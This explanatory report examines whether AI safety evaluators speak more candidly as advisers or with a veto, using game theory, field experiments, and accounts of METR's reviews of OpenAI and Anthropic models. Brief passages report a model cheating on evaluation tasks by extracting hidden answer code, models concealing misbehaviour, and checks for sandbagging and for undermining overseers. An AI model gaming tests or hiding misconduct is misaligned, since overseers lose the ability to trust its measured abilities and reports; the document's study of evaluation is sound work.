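The number of different messages the evaluator can credibly send depends on how far apart the two sides' preferences are. If the evaluator prefers an outcome *b* higher than the executive does, an equilibrium (a pattern of behavior in which neither side gains by changing its own behavior alone) with *N* distinct messages requires 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* to be less than 1. With *b* at 0.1, two messages give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so the evaluator can credibly send at most two. The executive's average loss is then 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, a formula that appears in Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), *The Informational Theory of Legislative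 Committees*. For two messages, the loss is 0.021 + 0.010, or 0.031.

| How much more the evaluator wants | Most messages it can credibly send | Executive's average loss when taking advice | Executive's average loss if the evaluator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

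When the difference is 0.25 or more, the evaluator has only one credible message, so the executive learns nothing from the advice and always sets the safeguards at 0.5.

In all of these equilibria, the evaluator loses candour by being vague, not by lying, and it is vaguest where vagueness does the most harm. When the difference is 0.1, "below 0.3" covers a fairly narrow range, but "above 0.3" covers both 0.35 and 0.95. A safety panel known to want more safeguards than the chief executive can therefore give useful reassurance, but has trouble conveying that one warning is much more serious than the last. An evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill and leans towards approval has the opposite problem, giving informative warnings but vague reassurances.

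### Why an executive might gain by giving up the decision

If the evaluator sets the safeguards itself, it always sets them 0.1 higher than the executive wants, so the executive's loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.010. If the evaluator only advises, the executive is right on average but sometimes badly wrong, for example when a risk of 0.95 gets safeguards of 0.65. These occasional large errors make the executive's average loss three times as high. The evaluator also does better when it sets the safeguards, because its average loss falls from 0.041 to zero.

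Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds well beyond one example. A decision-maker does better by delegating to a better-informed person than by asking for advice, unless their conflict is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the example above, delegation stops being the better choice when the difference reaches about 0.29, by which point the advice is already worthless.

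Dessein also considered a decision-maker who delegates but can reject the result. Having that power usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless their conflict of interest with the adviser is extreme, because the adviser again slants its proposals to get them accepted. A chief executive who lets a safety panel decide but can overrule it is in roughly this position.

The model only partly supports giving safety evaluators a veto. A panel that can refuse a release until the safeguards satisfy it comes close to setting them itself. The model is less informative about a panel that can only accept or reject one finished plan, which has much less control. Delegation also improves the decision without making anyone more candid, since an evaluator that sets the safeguards has no need to explain the risk to the executive. People outside the company may learn even less than before.

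The result also assumes that the adviser's bias is constant and known to everyone. A safety panel and a chief executive probably agree about most releases and disagree about a few expensive ones. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) explain that when the conflict depends on what the adviser has privately found, advice can be more informative, and either advice or delegation can work better. The comparison can also change when advice passes through an intermediary. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias, and for some degrees of disagreement this filtered advice serves the minister better than delegation.

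### Advice that only works if someone accepts it

An adviser may shade its advice even if it wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. Chung and Harbaugh (2018), in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, found that experts known to be unbiased still pander by recommending the action the decision-maker already favors. Decision-makers then discount the recommendation. An evaluator might think a six-month delay is the best response to a dangerous finding and a new filter the second best. If the chief executive likes filters and hates delays, the evaluator may recommend the filter to get at least something done. The written advice then understates how worried the evaluator was.

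*Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (Levit and Malenko, 2010) studies votes in which shareholders ask a company to do something and its managers may ignore the result. It concludes that when managers and shareholders want different things, these votes generally fail to convey what shareholders think, whereas binding votes can.

A safety panel with ten members shows how this can happen. Each member has examined different evidence, and they all think the company should delay a release if at least six of them find something worrying. The chief executive is keener to release and will wait only if at least eight vote for a delay.

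A member who found nothing worrying still has reason to vote for a delay. If the others vote honestly, her vote changes the outcome only when exactly seven of them have voted for a delay. In that case seven members have found a problem, which is enough by her own standard to justify waiting, so she votes for a delay too. Every other member can reason the same way, so they all vote for a delay whatever they found, and the chief executive learns nothing from the count.

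Now suppose the vote is binding and six votes are enough for a delay. Her vote matters only if exactly five others have voted for a delay, and five is too few by her standard. She therefore votes against it, as her evidence suggests, and the count again reflects what the members found.

Levit and Malenko found an exception. An activist investor who can discipline the managers can make a non-binding vote more informative, but only if the investor's interests differ substantially from those of the other shareholders.

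This assumes that reviewers calculate carefully and don't mind misreporting what they believe. Many would vote honestly because that is their job. But the example shows why a panel that expects a skeptical audience might sound unanimous, and why an executive might then dismiss its unanimity as routine.

### Why an adviser might speak more freely

There is also a good case that an evaluator without a veto has reason to be more candid. When an evaluator with a veto reports a half-formed worry, the report may stop a launch, and managers will want proof. The safest course for the evaluator is to keep quiet until the proof exists. An evaluator who can only advise has less to lose by mentioning the worry early. The OpenAI testers who thought the 2025 update to GPT-4o felt slightly off could say so based only on an impression. If saying so had been enough to stop the launch, some of them might have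 kept it to themselves.

A veto also gives other people a reason to pressure whoever holds it. Suppose a delay would cost a company $20 million. If critical reports are advisory and lead to a delay in one case out of ten, softening one saves the company $2 million on average. If the evaluator has a veto and a critical report always delays the launch, softening it saves the full $20 million. Managers can then justify ten times as much effort to argue with the evaluator, replace it or choose a friendlier one.

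Corporate votes provide some evidence of this kind of pressure. Babenko, Choi and Sen (2018), in *Management (of) Proposals*, examined shareholder votes on proposals that managers put forward between 2003 and 2015. Many more proposals passed narrowly than failed narrowly. Without interference, one would expect similar numbers of each, and Babenko and colleagues take the gap as evidence that managers manipulated the votes. The pattern was stronger at companies with less independent boards.

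But the pressure on an evaluator depends on how much its reports affect the decision, not on whether they are formally binding. If a chief executive always follows the safety panel's advice, managers have as much reason to pressure the panel as they would if it had a formal veto. An advisory evaluator is therefore freest to be candid when decision-makers ignore its advice.

Having to persuade someone can also improve the research behind the advice. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert chooses what to investigate. An expert who will make the decision studies only what matters to the expert, but one who has to convince someone else knows that the listener will discount such research, and in some cases gathers information that is equally useful to both instead. In those cases, advice works better than letting the expert decide. A safety team that needs the chief executive's agreement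 might measure how often a proposed filter blocks honest customers, which a team with a veto could leave to others.

The argument for shading is weaker when the reader can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with older research in which people can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Suppose an evaluator has a test score between 0 and 100, where a higher score means more danger, and wants the executive to be cautious. The evaluator will show a score of 95, so the executive will read silence as a sign that the score is lower. That gives an evaluator with a score of 80 a reason to show it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score in turn, until only the very lowest scores stay hidden.

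This works only for the score, and only if the executive knows that a score exists and is suspicious enough when it is missing. "The model answered 140 of 200 questions" is easy to check, but "a novice could now do serious harm" is a judgement, which an evaluator can slant. Safety findings usually contain both, so the conclusions will probably be slanted more than the numbers.

### Pollution auditors who reported what the factories wanted

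The best field evidence on candour comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

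- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent technicians measured again at a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the technicians found that 59 percent exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, well below what the measurements should have cost, so some auditors probably did not take them.

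With the four changes, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution under the new one, so the drop in false reports wasn't simply due to better auditors moving to the new system.

Auditors became much more truthful even though none in either group could close a factory or force it to install a filter. In this case, at least, the problem was that auditors depended on the people they were judging and nobody checked their work. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed.

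However, the auditors' reports went to a regulator that sometimes punished the plants. About one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the study. If an AI evaluator reports only to the company's chief executive, no regulator sees its findings. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for changing who pays and checks evaluators, but it doesn't show that honest advice would have much effect if only the company received it.

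### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing conflicts of interest can make advice worse. This is relevant to AI companies because they can't easily remove every conflict, which makes disclosure look like an easy alternative.

They asked 147 students to play a game with jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and guessed its value. Others, the advisers, examined the jar closely and gave the estimators a suggestion. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In the second case, only some estimators were told how their adviser was paid. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

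| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| How far suggestions exceeded the adviser's own best guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers exaggerated the value more than twice as much when they knew that the estimators had been warned. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more after the warning, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses got worse.

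Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, much as in the cheap-talk model. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both mechanisms in later experiments and found that each could make advice more biased. In another of Cain's experiments, 261 people played a similar game with the sale prices of real houses. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested an average of about $255,000 when they had to disclose how they were paid, compared with about $236,000 when they did not.

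Advisory status might similarly lead some evaluators to overstate dangers rather than understate them. A reviewer who knows that the chief executive will make the final decision may feel free to exaggerate, because someone else will weigh the danger against other considerations. This is only a guess, which the game didn't test because the estimators had the final say in every version.

Other researchers have reached more favorable results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure does best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Cain has a stake in this dispute, but the point is fair, since most biased advisers probably believe what they say. Deck and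 Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition helps only if clients want accurate advice, and the plants in Gujarat did not want it.

### Experiments that change who decides

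Neither the Gujarat study nor the coin-jar game varied the adviser's power. A few laboratory experiments have, and on the whole their results are more favorable to nonbinding advice than the theory is.

In Lai and Lim's (2012) *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, one player could either hand a decision to a better-informed player or keep it and ask for advice. In a game where delegation was worse for both players, nearly all the decision-makers kept their authority, and the advisers told the truth. In another game, where delegation was better in theory, many decision-makers still didn't delegate, apparently because they expected advisers to be more honest than the theory assumes.

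Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a larger experiment with 466 people in Amsterdam. A worker knew which of four situations applied, and a manager had to choose among three projects without knowing. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favorite gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, while the worker's favorite gave the worker 120 and the manager 10. The manager could first remove some projects from the list, and then either ask the worker for a message or let the worker choose.

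Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and misled the manager when their interests conflicted. Their messages carried more information than the simplest version of the theory predicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of trusting managers may be enough to make honesty worthwhile for workers when interests match. Managers often kept the decision for themselves. In earlier rounds, when managers had to delegate but could limit the worker's choice, they allowed an average of 2.6 projects if interests matched 75 percent of the time and 1.7 if interests matched 40 percent of the time.

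This is encouraging for routine releases but less so for difficult ones. If evaluators behave like these workers, an executive who has found their reports reliable for twenty routine releases has learned little about how candid the evaluators will be when a finding would have serious consequences for someone.

The experiment by Battaglini and colleagues is closer to a committee. Two advisers with opposite biases knew a number between 0 and 100, and a third person had to choose a value as close to it as possible. Under one rule, the third person could choose any value after hearing both advisers. Under the other, the third person could only accept one adviser's proposal unchanged or use a fixed default, which gave that adviser much more control. The main experiments involved 320 students in Hong Kong, who each played 30 rounds.

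The decision-makers did better overall when the proposals were only advice, most clearly when the advisers' biases were small. Restricting the decision-makers' choice didn't bring more information into the decision, contrary to one influential theory, and it let the proposing adviser shift the outcome in their own favor. Larger biases made the advice less useful whether or not the choice was restricted.

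Battaglini and colleagues found no significant difference between hearing one biased adviser and hearing two with opposite biases. When the two disagreed, decision-makers tended to ignore both and often chose a value near 50. A chief executive who hears from a cautious safety panel and an eager product team may similarly ignore both and keep the original launch date.

The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and none of the advisers had a safety board's power to stop a project that someone else is designing. A variant of the coin-jar game could test the effect of that power directly. All the advisers would first write down what they thought the jar was worth. The estimator would then decide whether to buy it, and half of the advisers could cancel the purchase.

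## What shapes what AI evaluators publish, and how findings are worded?

The auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories for their fees, whereas METR, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, depends on AI companies for access to their models. METR says it relies mainly on donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and turns down gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free computing on their models. But nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. A company may refuse access to an evaluator whose last report it disliked, and when it grants access, it usually sets conditions on what the evaluator may publish.

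### From secret tests to a desk in the office

METR ran its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude under a nondisclosure agreement. It later explained that it had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and that nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. It never received the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched, and it asked people not to call these tests audits.

By August 2025, METR could publish its findings, but only with OpenAI's permission. METR included a note on its independence in its GPT-5 report that year and has used much the same note since. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR explained that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI could also have used its agreement with METR to block publication of any risk assessment that drew on confidential material. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI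 would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

That is good evidence about OpenAI's edits but weaker evidence about METR's first draft, because people who know that a company's lawyers will read every page may leave a sentence out before the lawyers see it. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

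METR was also short of time. It received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, so it had about two days to rerun the tests for that draft. METR also relied on assurances it had not verified, for example that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring.

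Early in 2026 METR tried different terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI when it examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies could redact their own secrets but had no right to approve the final report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about the remaining weaknesses. Any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then left.

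METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced its choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

Dropping weak claims is good practice if the evaluator also drops those that favor the company. Suppose a draft contains ten weak claims in a company's favor and ten against it, and the evaluator cuts six, all of them unfavorable. The final report is easier to defend than the draft, but it now contains ten weak claims in the company's favor and only four against it. Only METR knows whether it was equally strict with favorable and unfavorable claims.

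These terms did not become standard right away. In June 2026, OpenAI again required approval of a METR report, this one on its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun working with "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that information and publish their conclusions.

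Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they report to an agency with power over the bank. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. It gives its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish.

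In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access at OpenAI. The program OpenAI announced on November 16 appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

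The assessments are fairly narrow in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and credited OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but thought the program fell clearly short of Altman's promise.

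The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) allow Apollo to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo soon used this right, saying by December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo eventually reports that it found no sabotage, readers will need to know what it was not allowed to examine in order to interpret that finding.

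| Arrangement | What evaluators received | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| First tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Early versions of GPT-4, but not the released one | Keep the findings secret |
| GPT-5 series at OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Models before release, and answers to questions | Approve the text, and block some conclusions |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | The strongest internal models and non-public data | Redact its own information, or withdraw silently |
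| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Offices, laptops and internal tools | Require redactions in set categories |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Access within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information, and request delays |

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

An evaluator may be allowed to publish a conclusion but not the reasons for it. Before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, METR had started a long study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

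METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

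Anthropic's reason is plausible but especially hard to check. If a study shows which methods make AI research faster, publishing them could speed up every rival, which people worried about AI risk would also want to avoid. Redacting those methods also protects Anthropic's lead, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular cut for safety or for competitive advantage.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on questions that another scientist might have answered differently.

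Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra had argued against this kind of trust in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gives her own views and not METR's. She wrote that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own view, trusting evaluators only not to lie. She added that publication would let rival companies copy safety methods that work, and would expose evaluators who are too friendly to the company they're assessing. She accepted that some redactions are unavoidable.

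An earlier review by METR shows that private evidence can change an evaluator's conclusion. In May 2026 METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion about risk in Anthropic's February report if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic published, which was all that most readers had. METR also used non-public material, including five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

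Mowshowitz read the November redactions as a sign that METR's full case for rapid acceleration was stronger than the public one. He would have preferred fewer cuts, but accepted them as a condition of getting the study. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without it reaching Anthropic's competitors.

Confidentiality affects discussion inside METR too. METR shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026). This reduces the risk of leaks, but the colleague best placed to challenge a draft may not be allowed to see the evidence behind it.

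### What employees may say

Employees see more than most outside evaluators, but companies have also restricted their speech. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later spoke publicly about Microsoft's test in India, refused to sign. After the report, Altman apologized, and OpenAI said it would drop the terms and release most former employees from them.

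In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

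The signatories argued that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. When findings are advisory, a chief executive may lawfully reject a safety panel's advice, so an employee who reveals the rejection isn't reporting a crime.

California's SB 53 partly closed this gap in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law. It also protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

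An employee who learns of an override still has to decide whether whistleblower protections cover reporting it. Suppose OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends another month of testing and the chief executive releases the model anyway. The release probably doesn't violate the company's framework, so the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the model creates a catastrophic danger. But the group may have wanted the extra month because it didn't yet know whether the model was dangerous. If the recommendation were binding, the employee would only have to show that the company had ignored it.

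The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't give the same protection to conversations with a journalist or with METR. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and one of them says he was warned about talking to outside safety organizations. Whatever OpenAI's reason for the firings, the reported warning gives other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator working alongside them.

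### Two episodes at Google

In March 2023, Google was preparing to release Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT. Two reviewers on Google's responsible innovation team thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and recommended against launching it. The New York Times reported the following month, citing two people familiar with the process, that the team's director, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down how severe the risks were.

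Gennai told the newspaper that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". Google told Bloomberg that she had passed the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

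Both accounts can be largely true, because an editor can add risks to a list and still delete the sentence at the end that advises against a launch. Even if the list grew, senior leaders could have read about Bard's faults without learning that two people who had studied them thought Google should wait. Unless someone told them another way, the leaders didn't override that recommendation, because they never received it. Google has not published either version, so outsiders can't judge whether Gennai's corrections made the evaluation more accurate or just milder.

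In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for research papers on sensitive topics, such as bias and face analysis. In at least three cases, the company had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. For a paper on recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses videos on YouTube, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding the real challenges.

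According to Reuters, a draft of that paper warned that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version described how they could promote accurate information and fairness. The authors also removed references to Google's products. A company has a fair reason to check papers for trade secrets, or for claims that its later work has made out of date, but neither reason explains a request about tone.

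### What does "did not reach the threshold" mean?

Most readers of a system card see only the final wording. Phrases that sound alike can support very different conclusions.

| Wording | What a reader may conclude | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| "The model did not reach the threshold" | The company judged that the evidence fell short | The model lacks the ability, or is nowhere near it |
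| "We cannot rule out that it reached the threshold" | The evidence fits both possibilities | The model probably reached it |
| "We found no evidence of deception" | The tests that evaluators ran did not reveal any | The tests would have revealed it |
| "We have no definitive evidence that it could help a novice" | Nobody has proved the danger | Testers found no signs of danger |
| "Less than a factor of two" | The estimate is below two | The estimate is well below two |

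In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determined that the models o3 and o4-mini did "not reach the High threshold" in any category. In the same system card, the company warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A reader who saw only the first statement would have missed how close the decision was. A month later, Anthropic wrote that it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections. The two companies may have thought their models about equally dangerous, even though OpenAI reported a result below its threshold and Anthropic reported uncertainty.

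An evaluator can accurately report that a model never completed a dangerous task in testing even if the model is sometimes able to do it. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 9.5 percent would still produce this result one time in 20, so the tests don't exclude that rate with the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a user who tried ten times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

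METR examined 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning for signs of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) and found none. An AI monitor checked 51 of them, and staff read the other 30. In earlier work, a similar monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples. METR called its evidence on this point "weak", but a one-sentence summary of the report could easily leave that word out.

Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol contains an even wider gap between the measurement and the conclusion. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

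| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

The top of the middle range is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR (2026) considered none of these figures a robust measurement, but it wrote that it did not believe the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because of the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's judgement may well be right, but it rests partly on figures from the company under review. Quoting only the judgement makes it sound as if METR's own tests had settled the question.

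METR also found some reassurance in incidents, reported to it by OpenAI, in which the model concealed misbehavior. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these fairly open attempts, it would probably also catch more serious ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It added that it might worry more if later models showed less misbehavior, since they might have learned to hide it. The first inference is the weaker one, because catching clumsy attempts shows little about how many skilful ones get through. METR acknowledged that a test before release can't settle this, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

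An evaluator may also sound cautious because it is answering a narrow question. In November 2026, METR called it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for AI-driven research. Cotra, a METR staff member, wrote more strongly on a personal blog that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". METR was judging the models as of July 15, while Cotra was describing the situation in November, so they may have differed because the facts had changed rather than because METR softened its official review.

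METR objected to Anthropic's wording. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative about the acceleration than "less than two".

### Do the published results support the claims?

Luca Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) argues that the test results in OpenAI's system card did not clearly establish the company's claim that its model o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, the model did at least as well as experts, which the system card didn't make clear. On a second test, OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. On a third, the model did worse than experts, but it lacked tools that they could use. These problems do not show that the model was dangerous.

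Zach Stein-Perlman reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). The companies published test scores, many of them high, and stated that their models were below the dangerous level, usually without explaining why the scores implied this or what score would have changed that conclusion. He also thought the companies often failed to draw out their models' full abilities. This is one critic's reading, and nobody has repeated the assessment with several independent scorers, which Wang and colleagues used for the White House commitments.

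Cotra doubts that outsiders can settle such questions by auditing companies' statements, because the claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to prove or disprove. An auditor can check whether a model scored 70 percent on a test, but can't check a claim that "the risk is low" unless someone has said how low, over what period and on what evidence.

Companies also choose which outside findings to put in a system card. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so the testers may have had criticisms even if a system card includes none.

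### Would a veto have changed the wording?

The Bard review is the clearest case in which advisory status affected a finding. Gennai said the reviewers had no say in whether to proceed, and by that reasoning their recommendation didn't belong in the document. If Google had needed their consent, nobody could have removed the recommendation as out of place, though she might still have pressed them to change it.

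Other limits on what evaluators publish would probably remain even if evaluators could block a release. Google's concern for its reputation is enough to explain the limits on its researchers in 2020, who were writing papers rather than advising on a release. Anthropic would have the same reasons to keep its research methods from competitors even if METR could block its models. Power over a release would also not have narrowed METR's range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

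METR's dropped claims are harder to explain. METR attributes some of its choices to the need for good relationships with companies, which points to dependence on access as a cause. But it needs those relationships partly because it has no authority to make companies cooperate. Giving METR a veto without a guaranteed right of access might make matters worse, since companies would have more reason to refuse it access. The published evidence can't separate the effect of having no veto from the effect of needing companies' permission.

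Comparing reports that needed a developer's cooperation with reports that didn't might help show whether that dependence affects how findings are worded. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three concern Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen. If METR wrote about those models more bluntly, that might be because it felt freer or because it had different things to report.

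A fairer test would have two teams evaluate the same model. The first would work before release under the company's terms. The second, without having read the first team's report, would repeat the evaluation after release using only public access, and would publish without asking the company. Differences in wording would then be easier to attribute to the company's terms, though the second team would lack the private evidence that sometimes changes METR's conclusions.

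An evaluator's wording may be mild for a harmless reason that even this test would miss: the company corrected mistakes after the evaluator objected to a draft, leaving less to criticize in the final version. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and its questions led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and its own review.

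## What changes when a finding can stop a release?

METR's questions led Anthropic to revise a risk report, but METR had no power to hold back the model. A few arrangements now give people outside a company's management some of that power. They range from the weakest, state laws that make a company follow its own safety policy, to the strongest, a government order that takes a model off the market.

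### Laws that hold a company to its own policy

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a finding binds a company only as far as its own framework provides. For example, a company that commits to installing a certain filter on any model that tests above a threshold is legally required to install it after such a result, but a company that commits only to having executives weigh the result complies once they have done so.

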